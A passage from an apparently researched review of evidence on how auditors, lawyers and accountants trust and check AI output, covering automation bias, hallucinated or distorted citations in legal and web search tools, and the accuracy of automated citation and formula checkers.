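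If auditors discount advice partly to protect themselves, a better explanation may not help, because they aren't objecting to the reasoning. But like the fuller memo, the writing exercise made auditors more receptive without giving them anything to check. The advice was good, so accepting more of it led them to challenge the client's aggressive rate. The experiments don't show whether auditors who feel more secure would also accept bad advice more readily.

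Other experiments suggest that auditors respond to more than the quality of the evidence. Gies Business (2025) reports that Commerford and Ulla found users' trust in an AI depended on how the firm described the AI's ability to adapt. Letting auditors provide input to an AI can also change how much they rely on it, but Huang and colleagues note that this effect depends on how strongly a person believes that outside forces control what happens to them.

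### Executives and auditors who trusted the technology

Clients reacted differently in an experiment by Estep, Griffith and MacKenzie, described in the Wisconsin School of Business' *Are Financial Managers Ready to Act on AI Audit Data?* (2026). In the experiment, 115 financial executives, most of them chief executives, finance chiefs or controllers, assessed the value of a fictional company's patent. They read that the company used either human specialists or AI for its valuations, and that the auditor's estimate came from a human or an AI. They rated how reasonable the auditor's estimate was, then decided how far to move the company's valuation towards it.

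Executives considered the auditor's AI almost as reasonable as a human auditor when the company used only human specialists. When the company itself used AI, they moved nearly 20% closer to the auditor's figure if it came from an AI, a difference of about $1 million in the patent's value.

The researchers assigned the company's method, so this result doesn't show that executives with real experience of AI trust it more. Participants may have found it awkward to reject an auditor's AI when their own company relied on one. Those who moved further towards the estimate also didn't necessarily show better judgment, since a patent has no agreed value to compare their answers with.

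A survey of accountants has also found signs of too much trust, though in a different technology. Campbell, Ramamoorti and Calderon (2023), in *Automation bias and the "Goldilocks Effect" in auditing blockchain*, asked members of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants how they would evaluate audit evidence from blockchains, which are shared digital records that are difficult to alter. Campbell and colleagues distinguish three responses:

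- The halo effect is excessive trust in the technology, which leads to too little auditing.
- The hype effect is excessive distrust, which leads to too much.
- The Goldilocks effect is the right amount of scepticism.

The halo effect dominated. But blockchain evidence is a record of transactions, not advice, and auditors may trust a record that is hard to alter while doubting a machine's opinion about loan losses. The survey also can't show how much checking accountants would do in a real audit, because it measured what they said about evidence.

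This work on auditors and executives provides evidence about acceptance but not about verification cost, because none of it compares how long people took to review AI output with and without an explanation.

### A research tool with sources and a model that reasons

Legal trials have measured time more often. *Lawyering in the Age of AI* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) found that access to GPT-4 made law students much more productive. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) compared two newer tools, Vincent AI and OpenAI's o1-preview. Vincent AI based its answers on legal sources it retrieved, so users could check the answers against those sources. o1-preview reasoned at length before answering but had no legal database.

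The participants were 127 students at two US law schools. According to Michigan Law Quadrangle (2025), each student completed two tasks without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent, in a randomised arrangement. The tasks included writing a client email, drafting a contract and analysing a complaint, the document that starts a lawsuit.

LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI shows some models can significantly improve* (2025) gives these results from the trial's first version:

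| | Vincent AI | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved, in five of six tasks | 14–37% | 12–28% |
| Improvement in quality, in four of six tasks | 8–15% | 10–28% |
| Hallucinations in all submitted work | 3 | 11 |

Students worked faster with either tool, and their work was clearer and better organised. o1-preview also deepened the legal analysis in three tasks. But the evidence that either tool made the work more accurate was mixed. The published version gives somewhat different productivity estimates, with significant gains of 50% to 130%.

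Students using the tool with sources produced fewer hallucinations. An early abstract of *AI-Powered Lawyering* also reports that students using Vincent produced about as many hallucinations as students with no AI. But the numbers are small. If both tools were equally likely to lead to a hallucination, a split at least as uneven as 3 to 11 would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

The researchers counted hallucinations in the work that students handed in, so the totals don't show whether Vincent produced fewer hallucinations or its sources helped students catch them. The trial also doesn't isolate the effect of the links to sources, because the tools differed in their underlying models and in how they prompted users. The time savings cover research, drafting and checking together, so a student could have spent longer checking and still finished sooner because the AI had written the draft.

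Both tools date from 2024, and current models are far more capable, so the number of hallucinations would probably be different today. Researchers still need to measure what reviewers catch when they use newer models.

### After the AI has done the first task

Using AI for one task might also affect how carefully people do the next. Holmstrom and Peters, in *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors' Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, propose two experiments to test this. They expect auditors who hand a task to AI to feel less in control, less competent and less connected to colleagues. They predict that this will reduce the auditors' motivation and worsen their judgment in a later task.

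In the first planned experiment, junior auditors will either estimate loan losses themselves or prompt an AI to do it. They will then answer questions about motivation and take a test of whether they look beyond an intuitive but wrong answer. In the second, more senior auditors will do the same kind of task before making a separate audit judgment. Some will first rank reasons for finding work rewarding, an exercise that earlier research suggests can increase motivation.

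The proposal is a registered report, so the researchers set out their hypotheses and methods before collecting data, and it contains predictions but no results. The planned experiments vary who does the work rather than what explanation the AI gives, but the prediction is relevant to any review that follows AI drafting.

A 2026 trial with law students provides some evidence that using AI does not harm later work. Four University of Minnesota law professors recruited about 100 second- and third-year students, according to Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*. The students wrote a memo that drew together the law from a set of materials, answered multiple-choice questions about those materials, wrote a second memo applying them to some facts, and revised it. Both groups had AI for the revision, but only one had it for the first memo.

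Using AI for the first memo did not interfere with students' later understanding of the material, according to TaxProf Blog. But AI tended to improve poor first drafts and make excellent ones worse. Part of this pattern could come from the grading, because an unusually high mark often reflects some luck, and the next mark tends to be lower. If AI did make excellent drafts worse, some strong students relied on it too much and accepted changes they should have rejected.

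### Finding the evidence for the reviewer

The clearest time savings in legal work come from tools that show people where to look. In *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024), 206 law students found information in legal complaints and judged the complaints' quality. Each student received a one-sentence AI summary, the complaint with passages highlighted by AI, both, or neither.

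Highlighting cut the time by about 30% with no measured loss of quality. The summary alone made no difference. Students with both were faster than those with neither, but slower than those with highlighting alone. The summary may have given them more to read and compare without removing any of the searching.

Nielsen and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Norkute and colleagues that timed the review of AI output. Two legally trained employees checked AI-written summaries of complaints for correctness and quality. Highlighting the words that had most influenced the AI cut their time from 148 seconds per complaint to 83. Highlighting words that appeared in both the summary and the complaint did not save time. The reviewers also expressed more trust in summaries with the useful highlighting, so it isn't clear how much of the 65 seconds they saved by checking faster and how much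 by checking less thoroughly. The experiment had only two reviewers, so the result might not apply to others.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative legal trial. When a person who is sued over a debt doesn't respond, a court can rule for the plaintiff by default, but staff must first check that the claim meets legal requirements. The researchers built a tool to help the Los Angeles court with these checks. A language model picks out relevant quotations and tables from the case files, which average about 55 pages. Software then confirms that each extract appears in the original, and the model writes a recommendation based on the extracts that pass. The reviewer sees the recommendation, a short reason, the extracts and a link to the source page.

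Sixty-six law students received 80 minutes of training and then reviewed 12 cases each, with or without the tool. They decided whether each case met seven requirements, such as having evidence of the last payment date. The table combines the published results, and all its figures except the number of defects are derived from them.

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds per requirement | 49 | 37 |
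| Decisions that were correct | 88% | 94% |
| Defects found, out of 89 | 67 | 75 |
| Valid requirements wrongly rejected, out of 931 | About 128 | About 70 |

(The last row covers the five requirements for which any case had a defect.)

Students with the tool were faster and found slightly more defects, but their largest improvement was in raising far fewer false alarms. Six of the eight extra defects concerned one requirement, that the plaintiff must not ask for more than the original complaint did. Worledge and colleagues caution that there were too few defects to draw firm conclusions about detection.

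The time savings fit the theory that explanations help by reducing search. Students saved about 30% or more of their time on four requirements that involved looking through many pages for a fact. They saved only 7% when checking whether the file contained proof that the person had agreed to the debt, which they could find in one place. They saved 18% when checking whether the plaintiff had documented each sale of the debt, which took more reasoning. Neither of these smaller savings was statistically significant.

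Students in the trial relied on the tool too much in some cases and too little in others. They caught most of its errors but accepted some that students without the tool got right. On its own, the tool was correct about 93% of the time, only one percentage point less than students using it. Since those students caught most of its errors, they must also have overridden roughly 3% or more of its correct recommendations, which cancelled out much of the benefit of catching errors.

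No group saw the recommendations without the citations, so the trial can't show how much the extracts added. Most of the gain in accuracy could have come from having good recommendations. The trial does show that trained people can review cited AI output faster than they can do the work themselves, with no loss of accuracy.

The tool might not save the court time. At the students' speed, checking seven requirements with it takes a little over four minutes, about as long as court staff now spend on a whole case. Staff are more experienced than the students and might be faster with the tool. The main benefit for the court might be better checks in the same four minutes. In a sample of 92 cases, the court had rejected none, although six had defects serious enough to prevent judgment.

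There is less evidence from practising lawyers. Worledge and colleagues cite an experiment by Tan and colleagues in which four intellectual-property lawyers saved substantial time using an AI that checked dataset licences. The experiment did not quantify any change in accuracy, so it is unclear whether the lawyers made more mistakes when they used the AI.

### When professionals trust AI too much or too little

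Algorithm aversion and automation bias seem like opposites, but the same person could show both, depending on what accepting the AI's answer involves.

In Commerford and colleagues' bank case, accepting the AI's evidence meant telling a client that its profits were too high, so discounting the evidence was more comfortable. A reviewer with a finished tax memo has the opposite incentive, because accepting the memo ends the work and may please the client. Under the cost-benefit account, we would therefore expect too little reliance on AI in the bank case and too much with the memo. But the account doesn't fully explain the bank case, because auditors faced the same awkward conversation when the evidence came from a human specialist and still proposed larger adjustments than they did with the AI.

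Whether the reviewer has a rival answer probably matters too. The auditors had two estimates in front of them and gave the AI's clearly less weight only when the client's looked well founded. A reviewer who sees only an AI draft has no alternative to prefer. If so, automation bias is the greater danger in ordinary advisory drafting, and algorithm aversion is more likely when an AI contradicts a client or a colleague. The direction of the advice could also matter within a single firm. Reviewers might check a memo that refuses a deduction more closely than one that allows it, but none of these experiments tested that.

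Professionals can also largely ignore a tool, as research on judges shows. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judicial decisions, concludes that software that scores a defendant's risk has had at most a very modest effect, and it finds no sign that judges use the software as a shortcut. The review covers only a few tools, mostly in the United States. Nielsen and colleagues cite an estimate that about half of the practitioners who had to use such tools complied only formally, often making decisions that didn't match the score. A risk score gives a judge a number and little to check, so this evidence applies more to unexplained advice than to source-linked answers.

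Encountering AI errors may make people more careful. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) reports a survey of 380 Indian law students in which those who had come across fabricated citations said they checked AI output more often. The causation could run the other way, since students who check more will find more fabrications.

There is some evidence that explanations correct algorithm aversion in professionals, mainly from Commerford and Holman's study of 98 managers, but much less that they correct automation bias. The default-judgment trial comes closest, but it tested citations and recommendations together. Several experiments with physicians give reason for caution, since they found that explanations did little to protect trained people from wrong advice.

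Huang and colleagues propose a procedure intended to guard against both problems. An accountant would record an independent estimate before seeing the AI's source-linked answer, then check the answer's evidence and reasoning, and document which parts to accept or reject. They have not yet tested it with accountants, and they acknowledge that it could backfire because the accountant's first estimate might be wrong and hard to abandon, and compulsory checks can become a formality. Like other forms of cognitive forcing, the procedure could also take more time than it saves.

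## Tests of AI citations and of the software that checks them

Most of the experiments on source-linked answers gave people genuine, relevant sources. In practice, the sources come from the AI tool, and links save reviewers time only if they usually lead to support for the claims. A citation can fail because the source does not exist, is out of date, is unsuitable for the question, or does not support the claim.

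### What a click reveals

| Fault | What the reviewer sees on opening the link | What the reviewer still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The source does not exist | An error page or an unrelated document | Rule out a moved page or a gap in the database |
| It is out of date | Usually a normal-looking document | Search for later changes |
| It is unsuitable | The name of the publisher | Decide whether that publisher is good enough for this question |
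| It does not say what the answer claims | A genuine document, often on the right subject | Find the relevant passage and read it |

Invented sources are the quickest fault to find and the best known, partly because they have turned up in court filings and consultancy reports. But a dead link doesn't prove that an AI invented the source. Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, found that between 2.1% and 15.5% of citations, depending on the model, led to pages that were no longer available. One model cited the US government's national climate assessment, an ideal source for the question, but linked to a website that the government had shut down months earlier.

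A working link is weak evidence that a source supports the claim it is cited for. In *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI*, Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues (2026) told Claude Opus 4.6 to support its claims about rare diseases with identifiers from PubMed, a database of medical papers. Of the 577 identifiers it produced from memory, 34 did not exist, 455 belonged to papers in unrelated fields, and only 88 led to relevant papers. Someone who checked only that each identifier opened a paper would have passed 94% of them. Reading the titles, which takes a few seconds longer, would probably have exposed most of the irrelevant ones.

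An outdated source is harder to spot because it predates its replacement and so may not mention it. Sometimes the text does contain a clue. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI tool that cited a section of Michigan's current code to show how the state calculates unemployment benefits. The section is genuine and still in the code, but its formula applies only to benefit years that began before October 2000. A reviewer would notice the date when reading the whole provision but might miss it when reading an extract.

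Clicking a citation usually shows who published the source, and a specialist can often judge at a glance whether it is suitable. When Seo and colleagues asked about vitamin A in fish oil, all ten models they tested reached the same conclusion. A reader could not tell from the answers alone that Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health while Google's and Perplexity's cited marketing blogs.

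The last fault is common, and it takes the most work to find because the reviewer has to read the source and compare it with the claim.

### How often AI citations fail

Seo and colleagues built a dataset called CiteTrace from 11,200 questions posted on 28 Stack Exchange forums, including ones on law and personal finance. In spring 2026, they put every question to ten AI models from five companies, all with web search, and downloaded the pages the models cited. This gave them 761,495 pairs, each consisting of a claim and a source the model cited for it.

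GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, compared each claim with the cited page and scored its fidelity from 1 to 5. The scale allowed for partial distortions, such as dropping an important qualification or reversing the source's meaning. Seo and colleagues counted a score of 1 or 2 as a failure, and 30.6% of the citations failed. Most scores were at the extremes, so a typical failure was a claim with no basis in the page rather than a slight exaggeration.

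Three people also graded a sample of 200 citations. The model's agreement with their majority verdict had a Cohen's kappa of 0.858 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

The researchers separately judged whether each source was suitable, based on the subject and the type of publisher. A personal blog might be acceptable for a question about cooking but not for one about medicine. They found 27.1% of citations unsuitable. They also tested whether the source's purpose matched the question, and 5.1% of citations failed. An advertisement cited for a factual answer would fail, for example. The published overlaps between these failures imply that about 47% of citations passed all three tests.

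No model did well on both fidelity and suitability. GPT-5 cited unsuitable sources 8.0% of the time but distorted 42.3% of its sources, while Claude Haiku 4.5 distorted 12.3% and cited unsuitable ones 30.1% of the time. Larger models from the same company were not much better than smaller ones, and Seo and colleagues attribute most of the variation to differences between the companies' search systems. An advisory firm may therefore get better citations from a tool that searches a good legal or tax database than from one with a larger model.

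Even when a model distorts few of its sources, a reviewer has to check many citations to clear an answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 distorted 13.1% of its sources, but it gave about 13 citations per answer, and 62.9% of its answers contained at least one distorted source. A reviewer who opened one link at random would find a problem only about 13% of the time.

These rates may not apply to professional tools. The researchers could not retrieve the pages behind 37% of citations, and argue that the true failure rates are higher because forums, which are often poor sources, blocked their software the most. However, about a quarter of the addresses that failed led to PDFs or office documents, a common format for judgments and official guidance. The software also kept at most 50,000 characters of each page, so a claim could look unsupported if the evidence came late in a long document. Several newer models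 have come out since the test.

### Legal research tools

Specialist tools search curated databases, which should reduce invented and unsuitable sources. An early and influential test by Magesh and colleagues covered commercial legal research tools, including some that vendors had advertised as free of hallucinations. According to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), the tools still hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. The models and products have since changed, so that result is now mainly of historical interest.

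In March 2026, Afane and colleagues published a newer test of survey tools from Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main US legal databases, and of STARA, a research tool that some of the team had helped to develop. They asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance law and compared the answers with a survey that government attorneys spend more than six months compiling.

| Tool | Correct answers | "Yes" answers that were right | Existing rules found |
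|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |
| STARA, after corrections to the attorneys' survey | 92% | 94% | 89% |

Westlaw's tool often cited real statutes that did not support its answer. One question was whether a state may recover overpaid food stamps by deducting them from unemployment benefits. For Alaska, the tool answered yes and cited provisions on food stamps and child support, neither of which allows the deduction. Of its 21 apparently wrong "yes" answers to this question, 20 were misreadings of this kind. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) also reported that both companies' tools often cited cases that did not support the stated principle.

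Lexis+ AI made the opposite mistake and missed most of the rules that existed. Source links make a wrong "yes" much easier to check than a wrong "no", because the reviewer can read the cited statute instead of searching the state's code. Lexis+ AI also changed 12 of 24 answers when the researchers asked about three states at a time instead of all of them.

The comparison favours STARA somewhat. Westlaw's tool accepted only 300 characters per query, so the researchers had to shorten the background they gave it. They also found that the attorneys had missed some relevant provisions, and that 135 of STARA's 181 apparently wrong "yes" answers were therefore right. They made no similar correction to the other tools' scores. Correcting Westlaw's would probably change little, since only 5 of the 47 apparently wrong answers they examined in detail were right. The test also covered only unemployment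 insurance law, so the tools might do better on an ordinary question about one jurisdiction.

### When most warnings are false

If people rarely open links, software could check the citations first and pass only the doubtful ones to a person. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested how well this works for academic references. The software had to decide whether each of the benchmark's 2,526 references was genuine or had a fault such as an invented title, the wrong authors or a false identifier.

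The usefulness of such a checker depends on its detection rate and its false-flag rate, which is the share of correct references it flags. But a reviewer who receives a flag wants to know how likely it is to be right, which also depends on how common errors are:

*share of flags that are right = (detection rate × error rate) ÷ [detection rate × error rate + false-flag rate × (1 − error rate)].*

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a detection rate of 47.6% and a false-flag rate of 5.0%. Suppose it checks 1,000 citations and 2% are wrong, the rate the researchers consider realistic for conference papers.

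- Of the 20 wrong citations, it catches 47.6%, or between nine and ten.
- Of the 980 correct citations, it flags 5.0%, or 49.
- It therefore raises about 58.5 flags, of which 9.5 are right. That is 16.3%.

This was the best result among the checkers the researchers had not designed. The table shows the same calculation for some of the others.

| Checker | Wrong citations caught, out of 20 | Correct citations flagged, out of 980 | Flags that are right |
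|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.5 | 49 | 16.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18 | 151 | 10.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 17 | 403 | 4.0% |
| The researchers' own software, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 for unclear cases | 20 | 36 | 35% |

The researchers developed their software alongside the benchmark, so they treat the last row as an upper limit.

A checker can still save a lot of work even when five in six of its flags are false. Suppose a person needs two minutes to settle whether a citation is genuine. Checking all 1,000 citations would take about 33 hours. Checking only Gemini's flags would take about two hours and find half the errors, while checking only Claude Opus 4.7's would take under six hours and find nine in ten. Each additional error found by using Claude instead of Gemini would take about 26 minutes of checking, which is little time if the alternative is an invented case in a court filing. A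 firm should therefore not choose a checker only by how often its flags are right. However, people who see mostly false flags may start to dismiss them, and the benchmark could not test this because it involved no reviewers.

The share of a checker's flags that are right depends on how often the citations are wrong, as well as on the checker's accuracy. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, asked eight generations of ChatGPT models to draft legal documents and looked up more than 8,000 of the cases the models cited. The share of citations that were invented or named the wrong case fell from around 25% with early models to 1.23% with a version of GPT-4o from 2024, but was 6.57% with GPT-5.1. At the GPT-5.1 rate, about 40% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's flags would be right if it performed as well on legal citations as on academic ones.

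Liu and colleagues also tested software that checks legal citations. They took excerpts from real appeal briefs, planted errors in half of them, and added some statements that language models had written about what cases decided. A GPT-5 agent that could search legal databases found 84.4% of the errors, but only 40.8% of its flags were right. Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, found 62.8% of the errors, and 76.1% of its flags were right. For both tools, a smaller share of flags would be right in documents with fewer errors.

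GPT-5 found 95.2% of altered quotations and 83.2% of misstated holdings, but only 52.8% of wrong page references. The last figure is low partly because the page numbers for many cases are available only in paid databases. The agent also found more than ten citation mistakes that the lawyers had made in the original briefs, which all predated ChatGPT.

These checkers vary in what they examine. HALLMARK covers only bibliographic details, so a perfect score would not show that the cited papers support the claims they are cited for. A citation can pass that check and still be one of the 30.6% that Seo and colleagues found to be distorted.

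### What incomplete records do to a checker

Many of the false flags came from gaps in databases. Liu and colleagues' test included 132 genuine citations that could not be found in CourtListener, a free collection of US court opinions. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as false, while GPT-5, which looked for other evidence, flagged 25.0%.

Kim, Brendel and Reizinger isolated the same problem by searching three academic databases for every reference. When they flagged references missing from at least one database, they wrongly flagged 72.9% of the genuine ones. When they flagged only references missing from all three, that figure fell to 4.9%, but the detection rate also fell, from 83.5% to 25.1%. The second rule misses, for example, a reference with a real title and the wrong authors, because a search by title still finds it.

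Gaps have the opposite effect when software checks whether a document is still in force. If a record doesn't mention a replacement, the software may treat the document as current. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested this with AI judges, which are language models that review another system's answers. They used 48 internet standards that newer standards had replaced, because the publisher keeps a reliable index of replacements. Each judge was given an answer citing the old standard as current, along with the titles, dates and summaries of both standards. The researchers had removed any statement about the replacement from this material.

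When the judges also had a correct record of replacements, they each caught 47 or 48 of the 48 errors. Looking up each document in the record without AI would have worked as well. The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the record. The table shows how many of the 24 affected errors each judge caught, depending on what it was given besides the two documents.

| Judge | No record | Record listing the old document as "in force" | Record saying "no replacement recorded" | "In force", with a warning that the record is incomplete |
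|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the incomplete record than with no record. In most of the missed cases the judge raised no concern, so a person relying on it would have had no reason to look further. The wording "no replacement recorded" was true but helped little.

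A warning restored most of the lost detections for three of the judges, but it also brought back false alarms. GPT-5.5 wrongly objected to 8 of 48 documents that a newer document had updated without replacing. It had made the same number of these errors when it was given no record, and none when it was given the incomplete record without a warning. Shah and colleagues suggest that the warning led the judges to ignore the record rather than weigh it against the documents.

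Internet standards are simpler than law. The test covered only cases where a whole document was replaced, but legislatures often amend a single paragraph. It also gave the judges the newer document, which a checker would in practice have to find first. Even a complete list of amendments would miss a separate statute that overrides a regulation, as in the tax memo example. Liu and colleagues add that CourtListener has no information on whether a case is still good law. A firm should at least find out what its checking software does when a record is missing, and have it report "not found" instead of "valid" or "false".

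### Checking answers by formula

Numerical answers allow a stricter test, because software can calculate the right answer and compare it with the AI's. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *FormaFin*, applied this test to loan covenants, the financial conditions a borrower promises to meet. A typical covenant limits total debt to three times annual earnings. The lender wants to know whether the borrower complies, how far earnings could fall before a breach, and how much more debt the borrower could take on.

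Their system works in four steps.

1. A small language model translates the covenant into a logical formula, once.
2. A solver, which is a program that applies the rules of logic and arithmetic exactly, puts the borrower's figures into the formula and calculates the answers.
3. The system compares these with the answers another AI gave after reading the covenant, and accepts those that match.
4. It flags the rest for a person.

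Hall and Eiers tested the system on 2,527 questions about 143 covenants from real loan agreements. Of the answers it accepted, 99.0% to 99.9% were correct, depending on which AI had produced them. It caught 95.6% to 99.7% of the wrong answers but also flagged about 5% of the right ones.

FormaFin's figures are the share of accepted answers that are right, while HALLMARK's 16.3% is the share of flags that are right, so they can't be compared directly. In the example with 1,000 citations, Gemini 2.5 Pro would leave about 941 unflagged, of which ten or eleven would be wrong. The citations it accepted would therefore be 98.9% correct, mainly because 98% of all 1,000 were correct to begin with.

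Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered 97.0% of the covenant questions correctly, so 30 in every 1,000 answers would be wrong. FormaFin would catch about 29 of them but also flag about 55 correct answers, so only a third of the answers it flagged would be wrong. FormaFin and Gemini 2.5 Pro have similar false-flag rates of around 5%, but FormaFin would miss one or two of the 30 errors, while Gemini 2.5 Pro would miss more than half of the wrong citations.

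FormaFin's accuracy doesn't depend on the quality of the AI that wrote the answers. One small model answered only 24.1% of the questions correctly, yet 99.0% of the answers FormaFin accepted from it were correct. A person would have to redo the answers it flagged, which would be most of them, so the tool would make that model safe to use but not efficient.

The formula can be wrong if the language model misreads the covenant. To detect this, Hall and Eiers had two separately trained models translate each covenant, and used the solver to test whether the two formulas would always give the same result. They did for 92% of covenants. On these, the system flagged at most 0.8% of right answers and caught at least 94.4% of wrong ones. A lender could send the other 8% to an analyst, who would need to settle each formula only once because it could be reused every quarter.

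The test was easier than real lending in some respects. Hall and Eiers made up the borrowers' figures and gave each defined term, such as earnings, as a single amount, whereas in practice lenders and borrowers argue about what counts as earnings. The researchers took the correct answers from two AI models' readings of each covenant and kept only the covenants on which the two agreed, which favours simple ones. The system was less accurate on covenants whose limits changed over time or under certain conditions, at 88.8% compared with 96.3% for the rest.

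Recalculation alone would catch few of the errors that AI systems make in financial research. *FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 190 wrong answers by AI agents that had searched company accounts. The model attributed 76.3% to missing, wrong or unsupported evidence, 16.8% to a wrong definition or method, and only 1.1% to arithmetic or similar accounting errors. Nobody checked its labels, but the gap between evidence errors and arithmetic errors is so large that moderate mislabelling would not change the conclusion. In one case, an agent looked in the wrong table and reported that Walmart's income outside the United States had fallen by 8.9%, when it had risen by 65.6%. Repeating the agent's calculation would have given the same wrong figure.

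Guan and colleagues built a checker that also tests the source, period, units and definition behind each number, and gives no verdict when it lacks evidence. The answers it accepted were right 99.8% of the time when it could compare them with data that companies had filed with the US securities regulator, but only 76.7% of the time on the agents' more open-ended research questions.

### Why a client's facts are harder to check

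The successful checkers all compared the answer with something reliable. A register shows whether a case exists, and a calculation has one right result once someone has settled the inputs and the formula. Neither check requires information about the client beyond the figures given to the software.

*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a real citation is not enough to support a piece of advice, because a legal authority supports a claim only for a particular jurisdiction, date, court and stage of proceedings. Software could check some of these conditions, such as the jurisdiction, if the draft stated them clearly, but others depend on how someone characterises the facts.

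For the tax memo, software could confirm that the regulation exists, correct the sum and retrieve the exclusion in paragraph (b), but it would need the enrolment papers to learn that the client was studying for a law degree. If the client had taken only some of the courses, someone would have to decide whether they formed part of a programme that would qualify the client as a lawyer. The covenants in FormaFin required no such decision because they set numerical limits and the figures were already labelled as debt or earnings.

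An AI model may still reason well about such facts, and current models do this much better than those in the older tests. But a second model's opinion is not an independent record, and a firm needs reference answers to measure how often that opinion is wrong. These answers are expensive to produce and may contain mistakes, as the government attorneys' survey did.

Human reviewers miss many errors too. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, He, Gu and colleagues (2026) planted mistakes in Chinese financial documents. The reviewers found 61% of general mistakes, such as impossible dates, and 44% of reasoning errors, such as text that contradicted a table. GPT-4o, now well out of date, found 79% and 57%, but most of its flags were wrong. The researchers had used GPT-4o to write the errors, which may have helped it find them. Even so, a firm that tests checking software should measure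 its own reviewers on the same documents, because comparing the software with a perfect reviewer would make the software look worse than it is.

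## Field data and surveys on time spent checking

Field data can show whether people finish sooner or serve more clients, but rarely how many of the AI's errors they miss. Researchers running an experiment know which of the AI's answers are wrong, but usually nobody in a working firm does, because finding out would mean checking everything again.

### More clients and a faster close

*Human + AI in Accounting* (Choi and Xie, 2025) is the most detailed field study of accountants. It combines a survey of 277 accountants with data from a company that sells AI accounting software, covering hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and midsize firms.

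A survey described in Journal of Accountancy's *Calculating AI's impact on CPAs* asked accountants about their clients, hours and tasks over three consecutive workweeks. Those who used AI supported 55% more clients per week and billed 21% more hours than those who didn't. They also spent about 3.5 fewer hours of a 40-hour week on data entry, and more time on client communication and quality assurance.

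If the two averages describe similar accountants, AI users billed about 22% fewer hours per client. They may have worked faster, checked less or had simpler clients. The extra quality assurance is also ambiguous because it may include time spent checking the AI's entries.

In the transaction data, firms that used AI sorted transactions into 12% more distinct accounts and closed their monthly books 7.5 days sooner. The average close took about three weeks from the end of the month, according to *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025), so this is a reduction of about a third. More detailed books are more informative, for example when they separate bonuses from other payroll costs, but they aren't necessarily more accurate, since an accountant can still put a payment in the wrong category.

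Neither comparison shows that AI caused the differences. The firms chose to use AI, which Choi and Xie acknowledge in registering a follow-up experiment, and well-organised firms may both adopt software early and close their books quickly. The researchers also assigned AI at random in a pilot experiment, and people who had it categorised transactions faster and more accurately. That is better evidence, but only about bookkeeping. *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the "Boring" Stuff* (Murray, 2025) reports that AI had hardly affected audit, tax strategy and valuation at the time.

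### Who acts on a low confidence score

The software attached a confidence score to its suggestions. Such a score can save time by showing reviewers which entries need attention, if they act on it. More experienced accountants tended to step in when the score was low. Less experienced ones "may rely on the AI even when its confidence is low" or may underuse its suggestions, according to a passage from the study quoted by CFO Dive.

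MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive* also reports that accountants generally still followed the AI's suggestions on uncertain transactions. This may be partly because finding an alternative takes time. A low score marks an entry as doubtful but doesn't show the right category. A senior accountant can often think of it at once, while a junior may have to look it up or ask someone.

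Experienced accountants also used the AI more than other accountants did for categorising transactions, but less for accruals, which record income and costs in the period they belong to rather than when cash changes hands. Accruals require more judgment, so the AI's entries for them are probably harder to check.

### Where reviewers get their experience

If experience makes people better reviewers, a firm that gives its routine work to AI may have fewer good reviewers later. For *AI Use in Auditing*, Seethamraju and Hecimovic interviewed 14 people about this risk, most of them partners, managers or technology specialists at Big Four firms. One partner said that an AI tool limited to a little manual work would not learn enough to be useful, but that if it took over work that needs judgment, "auditors would lose experience".

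The firms mostly limited their tools to narrow tasks and made them optional, although managers who declined a tool had to explain why. At one Big Four firm, AI does the first pass of a test, such as one on operating expenses, and an auditor reviews the result. Interviewees thought careful design and training could control complacency. The partner who described the dilemma also expected juniors to gain enough technical skills to make up for the repetitive ones they would lose.

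Seethamraju and Hecimovic caution that these views may be optimistic. They saw no explicit loss of competence, but the tools were new, and interviews can't measure whether auditors have become worse at finding errors. Half the interviewees were audit partners, and some firms were promoting the tools to clients, so the interviewees had reasons to be positive.

A senior manager said in an interview that the firm avoids tools whose workings are hidden, because clients wouldn't accept them and the audit file wouldn't meet documentation standards. An auditor may therefore need an explanation for the file even if reading it makes the review longer.

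Explanations might help with training too. Seethamraju and Hecimovic cite work on older decision software in which Arnold and colleagues found that explanations suited to a novice's knowledge could limit deskilling. They also cite Jensen and colleagues, who found that experts were unlikely to look at such explanations.

### Richer reports and less accurate forecasts

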